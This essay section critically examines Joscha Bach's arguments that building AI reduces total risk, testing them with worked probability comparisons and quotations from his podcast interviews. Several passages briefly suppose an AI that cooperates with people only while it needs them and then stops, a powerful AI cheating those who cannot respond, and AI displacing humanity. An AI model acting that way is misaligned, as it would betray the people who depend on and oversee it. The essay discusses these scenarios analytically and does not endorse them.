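Bach made his most important concession in Vienna, where he told The Recursive that people must learn to align themselves around shared purposes before they can align AI with them, and that "if we cannot align ourselves, skeptics are justified". Yet in the talk Benzinga reported earlier that year, he had given humanity's "inability to stay aligned with survival" as one reason to build AI. The worse that inability is, the more people need AI's help and the less likely they are to build an AI that provides it.

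### The comparison in numbers

Bach's argument holds only if building AI lowers the total risk, including the risk from AI itself. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the background risk over the next century is 50 percent and AI would reduce it to 20 percent. Without AI, the chance of survival is 50 percent. With AI, people have to survive both the AI itself and the remaining background risk, so if the AI's own risk is *a*, their chance is (1 − *a*) × 0.8. That is better than 50 percent as long as *a* is below 37.5 percent.

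Now suppose the background risk is 2 percent and AI reduces it to 0.8 percent. Building AI is then better than never building it only if (1 − *a*) × 0.992 is greater than 0.98, which means *a* must be below about 1.2 percent.

Building AI lowers the total risk only if the AI's own risk is below *rb* / (1 − *b*(1 − *r*)), where *b* is the background risk and *r* is the share of it that AI removes. Taken literally, Bach's line about humanity continuing means that humanity has no chance without AI, which would make *b* 100 percent. Any AI with the slightest chance of going well would then be worth building. The result therefore depends heavily on whether he means this century or the next ten million years.

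Whether the risk is of collapse or extinction matters just as much. Bach thinks something like collapse is more likely than not, so 50 percent is a fair stand-in for his estimate. He thinks extinction is unlikely in the near term, so his figure for that might be closer to 2 percent. It would be a mistake to compare a 50 percent chance of collapse with a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone and conclude that AI is safer.

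One way to compare them is to decide how much worse extinction is than collapse. Suppose that without AI there is a 48 percent chance of a collapse with survivors and a 2 percent chance of extinction. Suppose also that AI cuts both chances by 60 percent, but that any disaster it causes kills everyone.

| How bad extinction is compared with collapse | AI's own risk must be below |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 37.5% |
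| 10 times worse | 4.2% |
| 100 times worse | 1.5% |

Longtermists usually think extinction is far worse than a collapse that people can recover from, because extinction also prevents all later generations from existing. Bach calls himself a longtermist, so he should tolerate much less AI risk than his forecast of collapse suggests. He can avoid this conclusion by counting AI successors as descendants, but then he is arguing for AI to succeed humanity.

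Ord's published estimates are weak evidence against Bach's view. In *The Precipice*, Ord gave a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within a century, including 1 in 10 from AI. He defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, which excludes a collapse that people recover from. His figures leave roughly 7 to 9 percent for all other causes, so even an AI that eliminated those risks would add more risk than it removed.

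But Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If AI's risk were 3 percent and the background risk stayed at about 8 percent, an AI that removed 60 percent of the background risk would be worth building, because it would remove about 5 percentage points of risk and add only 3. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He described some changes in AI that raised its risk and others that lowered it.

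The 60 percent is also a generous guess. The largest specific danger on Ord's list after AI is an engineered pandemic, at about 1 in 30. An AI that helps researchers design vaccines may also help someone design a virus, so it could raise that risk overall.

### Building it later

Bach does not think it is possible never to build AI, which is the alternative considered so far. He told Trazzi on The Inside View that AI was "pretty much certain" to happen, and that people could influence only who builds it and how. If he is right, the practical question is whether to build it now or later.

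Suppose AI's own risk would be 20 percent if people built it today, and that life afterwards would be the same whenever they built it. With a background risk of 50 percent per century, spread evenly, a ten-year delay carries a risk of about 6.7 percent. The delay still improves the overall chance of survival if safety work in that time cuts AI's risk to below about 14.3 percent. With a background risk of 2 percent per century, the delay carries a risk of only 0.2 percent, and cutting AI's risk to just under 19.8 percent is enough.

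So even someone as pessimistic as Bach should accept a ten-year delay if it would reduce AI's risk by a third. He doubts that it would. He asked Trazzi whether he had "ever seen any kind of evidence" that things got better because people delayed them. Trazzi gave the example of the restraint that had prevented nuclear war. Bach replied that nobody had wanted that war, so nobody had delayed it.

Thalidomide is a better example. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of the sedative because she wanted more evidence that it was safe. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children elsewhere, but the United States had only a few cases. The agency approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent its use in pregnancy. The delay helped because researchers learned that the drug caused birth defects,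 which changed how doctors used it.

Bach prefers to regulate after problems appear. If governments had slowed down cars, he said, safe cars would have arrived "later and worse". In Vienna he told The Recursive that if the early internet's designers had tried to prevent every harm, people today would have only teletext, the pages of text that broadcasters sent to televisions. He accepted that AI will need regulation, but wanted lawmakers to weigh the benefits their rules would block as well as the harms they would prevent.

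The history of cars also shows how much harm waiting can do. When Congress passed the first major federal law on vehicle safety in 1966, about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Society could absorb those deaths and learn from them, but the comparison is about the risk of a mistake that kills everyone, which would leave no one to learn from it.

Bach has a stronger objection to a ban. He told Trazzi that existing language models might already be good enough to combine into an AGI, so stopping new ones might not be enough. If researchers had to give up large models, they might look for designs that need less data and computing power, which could be more dangerous and harder to police. A badly designed pause could therefore last ten years without reducing the risk from AI.

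Bach is less convincing about why people want to slow down. On *Digital Disruption* he blamed news organizations that see AI as a threat to their business, and "obstructionists" who expect AI to kill everyone and were encouraging Senator Bernie Sanders to seek moratoriums on data centres. But in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower progress. According to FQxI's *Could AI Become Conscious?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI said much the same that day. Both run companies that make money from AI, so a threat to their business does not explain their view.

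### The last chance

Bach's final reply is that delaying AI could mean never building it. He has said that another AI winter, a period when funding and interest dry up, "might have been our last chance". He doubts that people can sustain advanced technology for many more decades. He told Trazzi on The Inside View that humanity had only recently become able to build thinking machines "before we burn ourselves out".

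With the same 50 percent background risk, a ten-year pause that halved AI's risk from 20 to 10 percent would raise the chance of success from 80 to about 84 percent. If never building AI counts as losing everything, a chance of just 5 percent that the pause becomes permanent would cancel that gain.

History gives little reason to think a pause would become permanent. Funding for AI fell sharply in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, and research recovered both times. For Bach to be right, industrial society would have to break down before the next recovery, and the survivors would have to be unable to start again, which he did not expect in 2020. But advanced chips depend on an unusually fragile supply chain. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them, and survivors of a collapse might need generations to replace it.

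A planned slowdown is also different from an AI winter. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast recorded in July 2026, describe a proposal for the United States and China to agree to slow AI development. Economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. In an AI winter, investors leave and researchers find other jobs, but under this plan the money, chips and expertise would remain when the slowdown ended.

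## Why he is not alarmed

Bach is calm partly because he thinks AI lowers the total risk. He gives other reasons in the same interviews, and most of them don't depend on industrial civilization being in danger. Few of them would reassure someone who thinks AI is likely to kill people.

### Grateful to be aboard

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, Bach offered Fridman a choice of two lives. In one, he would be born into a sustainable farming society of 400 million people at most, with no internet and little chance to travel. In the other, he would be born into an "insane world", doomed because it had burned its fuel in a single century. Bach said of the second, "I think I like this one," and compared it to being on the Titanic with the iceberg in view and no sign that the ship would miss it. Many passengers are in denial, he said, but without the Titanic they would never have been born.

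In 2018 he ended his remark to Danaylov about humanity's best and last level with "But it's still the best level." In 2023 he told Trazzi that people should be grateful for this way of life, which has lasted only three or four generations, instead of grieving that it may not continue.

Anyone can be grateful for modern plumbing, whatever they expect to happen next, but the Titanic comparison's value as a reason for calm depends heavily on Bach's pessimism. It offers consolation for a loss that he thinks people probably can't prevent. The iceberg also stands for the overuse of resources, so the comparison doesn't bear directly on AI. Someone who fears AI could agree that this is a wonderful time to be alive and conclude that there is more to lose. The real Titanic's lifeboats had room for nearly 1,200 people but only about 700 survived, so what people did after the ship hit the ice still mattered.

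### If someone will build it anyway

Bach told Trazzi on The Inside View that AGI was almost inevitable because the components already existed and somebody would put them together. He said a hedge fund would be stupid not to try, and that if American rules made language models too expensive to build, people in Russia, in Iran or in their own basements would carry on. He compared himself to a hobbit in *The Lord of the Rings*, who can't turn the villain Sauron into a hobbit by setting a good example and can only be the best hobbit possible. For Bach, that means trying to make sure that some of the AI people build is good.

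Both this argument and his pessimism about civilization depend on the premise that countries cooperate poorly. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, he said that a coordinated effort to stop AI would be as difficult as one to stop carbon dioxide emissions. If countries cooperate better than he thinks, both forecasts become weaker.

His pessimism also weakens the argument. In the same answer to Trazzi in which he called AGI almost inevitable, he warned that if another AI winter came, humanity might not get another chance to build it. These claims conflict unless qualified. The most sensible reading is that someone will build AGI if industrial society lasts long enough, so an early collapse would make AGI less likely.

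Even if AGI is inevitable, it could still be terrible, and its timing and design could still vary. Bach thought it could arrive any day or take 80 years, though he leaned towards the next few years. Trazzi asked whether he would want to change anything about AGI if it were certain to arrive on 1 January 2028. Bach said he would, because people can't avoid hitting a wall but can change its shape and perhaps make it permeable. People who fear AI could work on that, but it isn't a reason to think AI is safe.

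### Whether worrying helps

Bach believes that a lasting personal identity is a story the brain tells itself, and that people who give up the story lose their fear of death. Trazzi asked whether such people would have no need to worry about AI. Bach replied that "worrying about anything in some sense is a choice". He said people should want the emotions that are most appropriate and helpful for what matters to them, rather than to feel as happy as possible.

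None of this depends on what happens to civilization. Trazzi accepted the standard but drew the opposite conclusion. He said people who worry may see a danger sooner and work on making AI systems more robust, while if everyone talks themselves into optimism, that work may not get done. If the world is dangerous, he would rather feel afraid. Bach pointed out that Trazzi could go outside and be hit by a car. Trazzi asked how likely that was, and guessed one in a thousand or less. He was right to ask, because the appropriate amount of fear depends on the odds, which general advice about emotions doesn't provide.

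Bach had a stronger case about panic. He ended the interview by telling listeners who were too frightened to sleep to take a break, because terror would not help them however the world works. Research on health campaigns gives each man some support. Kim Witte and Mike Allen's *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000) found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also offered people something effective to do. Without that, people tended to become defensive. So fear may well help researchers who can work on AI safety but do little for listeners who can't.

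Bach also warned that frightening people is a way to control them, as cults do, though he thought it excusable if the person doing it sincerely believed it was justified. Trazzi answered that optimists influence people too, by encouraging investment and lobbying against regulation. Bach has also appealed to fear himself. According to Benzinga, he told his audience in 2025 that he was more afraid of AI not being built.

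### "You die, Joscha"

In June 2023 Bach debated Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. According to the summary published with the episode, *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk* (2023), both hoped that people and AGI would live in harmony, and both thought this would take a lot of work. But Leahy expected a bad outcome by default and thought regulation was worth exploring, while Bach thought global control of AI was unrealistic.

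Leahy agreed that it would be good for everyone to have a pocket AGI fully aligned with human values, but said someone would have to work out how to make it, and "if you don't do that, you die, Joscha, you die". Trazzi felt that Bach had never really replied, so he read him the passage on The Inside View. Bach said he expected to die within about 30 years anyway. He agreed that somebody had to make good AGI, but told Trazzi that it "doesn't have to be you".

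The certainty of death doesn't make an early death matter less. Doctors treat patients who will all die eventually, and murder is a crime even though every victim was mortal. A catastrophe takes away the time people had left. Bach, who was about 50, would have lost around 30 years, and a ten-year-old would lose more than twice that. If people alive now have about 40 years left on average and everyone died tomorrow, they would lose over 300 billion years of life in total, and no later generation would be born.

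In 2020 Bach told Fridman that for most people, the fear of death is the fear of dying before they have finished what they feel they have to do. He told Trazzi that his parents were fine with "checking out" once they had done everything their generation had to do, and that people project themselves into the future by having children. He was mostly trying to survive until his own children had left home. If an AI killed everyone, nearly all of them would die in the way Bach says most people fear, with things left to do, and their children would die too.

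Trazzi objected that it was strange to stop caring about humans because they all die in the end. Bach said this was not his argument. He meant that being human is only one way of being conscious, and that consciousness could also run on something other than a human brain.

Mortality would be a better reason for haste if AGI could cure ageing and disease. About 60 million people die each year, so if AGI prevented every death as soon as it arrived, a ten-year delay might result in 600 million more deaths, equal to roughly 7 percent of the people now alive. Even then, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 7 percentage points. Bach only hints at the argument from mortality, which would apply just as well in a civilization with no other problems.

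### The longest game

Bach's deepest disagreement with people who fear AI is about what they should protect. He told Fridman in 2023 that he didn't think life on Earth was about humans. He cares more about complexity, which he described as "resisting entropy by building structure that develops agency and awareness". Entropy is roughly disorder, which living things use energy to hold off for a while.

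He concludes from this that good action means playing the longest game, or acting so that agency and complexity last as long as possible. His example of a short game is cancer, because a tumour outgrows the healthy cells around it but usually dies with the body it kills.

He connects this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tries to treat others as though everyone would have to face one another for eternity. He thinks non-human agents could discover the same rule. He would therefore align AGI with the agent that plays the longest game, rather than with people, whom he calls transient, egotistical and stupid. He calls this agent God, borrowing Thomas Aquinas's idea of the best possible agent.

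Length can't be Bach's only standard, since cyanobacteria have lasted for more than two billion years and he doesn't want a planet of them. When he described the game to Fridman, he added that the player should be doing "interesting stuff", which brings in his own taste. His preference for complexity is also an aesthetic, though he criticizes Yudkowsky for committing himself to a "narrow human aesthetic".

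A long game is also less likely to lead to cooperation when one player is much stronger. In the earlier example of the two countries, neither gained by cheating because the other would stop cooperating. If the victim couldn't respond, a longer game would only increase the gains from cheating. People might be similarly unable to respond to a very powerful AI.

Trazzi raised a simpler version of this problem when he said that someone might benefit from cheating Bach if Bach had only months to live. Bach answered that taking things for yourself and leaving nothing behind is pointless. An AI that already shared Bach's goals might agree, but people who fear AI doubt they can build one with those goals.

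### The microbes that might have objected

Bach uses the history of photosynthesis to argue for letting such a change happen. Before it, he told Trazzi, life was mostly films of microbes. Then some organisms began using carbon dioxide from the air to build their own structure, which eventually made plants and animals possible. He asked Trazzi to imagine a microbe clever enough to see this coming and to suggest a delay of a few billion years, because the newcomers would displace so many of its kind. When he told Fridman the story, it was fungi who wanted to slow photosynthesis down and regulate it. (Fungi actually evolved much later. The organisms most at risk were microbes that oxygen poisoned.)

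Trazzi was briefly persuaded, but then pointed out that the analogy leaves out the risk of failure. He said the microbes wouldn't press the button if they had a 10 percent chance of becoming something better and a 90 percent chance of all dying. Bach responded with a long comparison to the intelligent forests of *The Lord of the Rings* and gave no odds of his own.

The success of photosynthesis is weak evidence about AI's chances, because anyone looking back at photosynthesis lives on a planet where it turned out well. Photosynthesis may even have come close to disaster. One hypothesis is that the new oxygen destroyed the methane that had kept the Earth warm, helping to cause a severe ice age.

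Unlike microbes, the people who lose out have plans and families to grieve for, and can object to being replaced. Bach first brought up photosynthesis when Trazzi asked whether he would accept the deaths of his wife and children if a thousand new AGIs with much richer experiences came into being. He never said yes or no, but he refused outright when Trazzi offered him $10 to let someone kill his dog and wipe the family's memory of it.

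Leahy holds that any moral theory that ends in sacrificing people like this must be wrong. A viewer's list of quotations under MLST's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy [HQ VERSION]* (2023) attributes to him the line "I don't want my mom to die." Bach told Trazzi that a preference like this can't settle the matter, because people can change what they want. Parents, for instance, make themselves want to take a child to the dentist. That is true, but it doesn't show that people should stop wanting their families to live. Bach has also said that what he cares about is other conscious agents. People are conscious agents, so even by his standard their deaths would count against the change.

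Someone can value complexity above humanity without making any forecast about industrial society. Human extinction might seem less bad to that person, but they would still have reason to fear an AI that left nothing conscious behind. Bach has this fear himself, and told Trazzi he was worried that AIs and people might fight until the planet was "basically formatted".

### Yudkowsky, Kaczynski and the way back

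Bach's pessimism matters most in his reply to Yudkowsky. In 2023 Fridman asked Bach to make the best case for Yudkowsky's warnings and say where he disagreed. Bach said he didn't find the counterarguments many people used to dismiss the warnings convincing, and that the fear made "total sense" from Yudkowsky's perspective. He then compared it to the thinking of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995.

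Bach compared Kaczynski's and Yudkowsky's views of where technology is heading. He said Kaczynski thought technological society could not be made sustainable and would destroy the environment and then people, so the only way out was to go back. Bach saw a similar fear of progress in Yudkowsky and said, "I take it quite seriously." He said Yudkowsky would not be willing to send bombs to anybody. But he thought Yudkowsky's 2023 *Time* article calling for a halt to AI development might scare a reader into violence, and that Yudkowsky would have to take responsibility if it did.

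The likeness is weaker than Bach suggests. Kaczynski's manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), dealt mainly with the loss of freedom and only briefly with the environment. Yudkowsky objects to building a machine smarter than people before anyone knows how to control it, and doesn't want to abolish industry.

Bach's own view is closer to the one he attributes to Kaczynski. He too thinks that industrial society is unsustainable and heading for a crash, but he wants to go forward because he considers the old ways of life miserable and the present one temporary. He therefore sees preventing AI as "a very big sin". Someone who expects industrial society to keep going despite its problems has much less reason to agree. Bach also told Trazzi that he didn't trust people who wanted to lock in the status quo, and Trazzi replied that he only wanted to improve the odds of a good outcome.

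Bach lived through the end of one industrial state, East Germany, and drew on that experience to advise young people near the end of his 2023 conversation with Fridman. He said that Western companies had bought the local factories and closed them, and that he and his friends couldn't afford restaurants or cinema tickets, so they opened a café and a community cinema of their own. His lesson was that creating things is more satisfying than consuming them. He didn't apply it to AI or offer the experience as a reason for his calm. It would be a poor guide to a global collapse in any case, because East Germany joined a rich neighbour that spent vast sums on rebuilding it.

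### The research he wants

Bach is calm about AI but doesn't think people should build it carelessly. He told Trazzi that it would be a bad idea to "wake up the internet" and hope for the best. He would start with a system about as capable as a cat, limit its computing resources, and study how it becomes aware of itself. He would build it from scratch rather than from a language model, because he thinks language models imitate text without any needs of their own.

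He also wants safety protocols like those in biotechnology, where laboratories match their precautions to the danger of the organism. But he added that people also have to make vaccines, by which he meant research into conscious AI that can share purposes with people. He called this the most important AI safety research in the world. He reasons that a system that understands its own situation can question its instructions, while a golem will carry out a bad script to the end.

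He is less enthusiastic about safety work aimed at preventing harm. When Trazzi asked what share of AI spending should go to safety, Bach responded by asking how much Hollywood should spend on making its films about AI safe. He thinks every company with a red team, which looks for ways a product could do damage, also needs a "green team" to look for benefits that too much caution would block.

Bach's own explanation shows a limit of the cat comparison. He said cats cooperate with people partly because they would otherwise have to find their own food. An AI that needed people to keep it running might cooperate for the same reason, and stop once it no longer needed them. Researchers could therefore learn a good deal from small experiments about how self-awareness develops and still not know how a more powerful system would behave.

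Conscious machines might also suffer. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger opposes creating superhuman intelligence partly because it could suffer on a superhuman scale. Bach told Fridman he doubted this, because an advanced mind would soon learn to control the signals that cause its pain. He added that a very fast mind might experience a long stretch of unpleasantness first. But his answer applies only to minds that can redesign themselves, which the cat-like systems he wants to start with might not be able to do.
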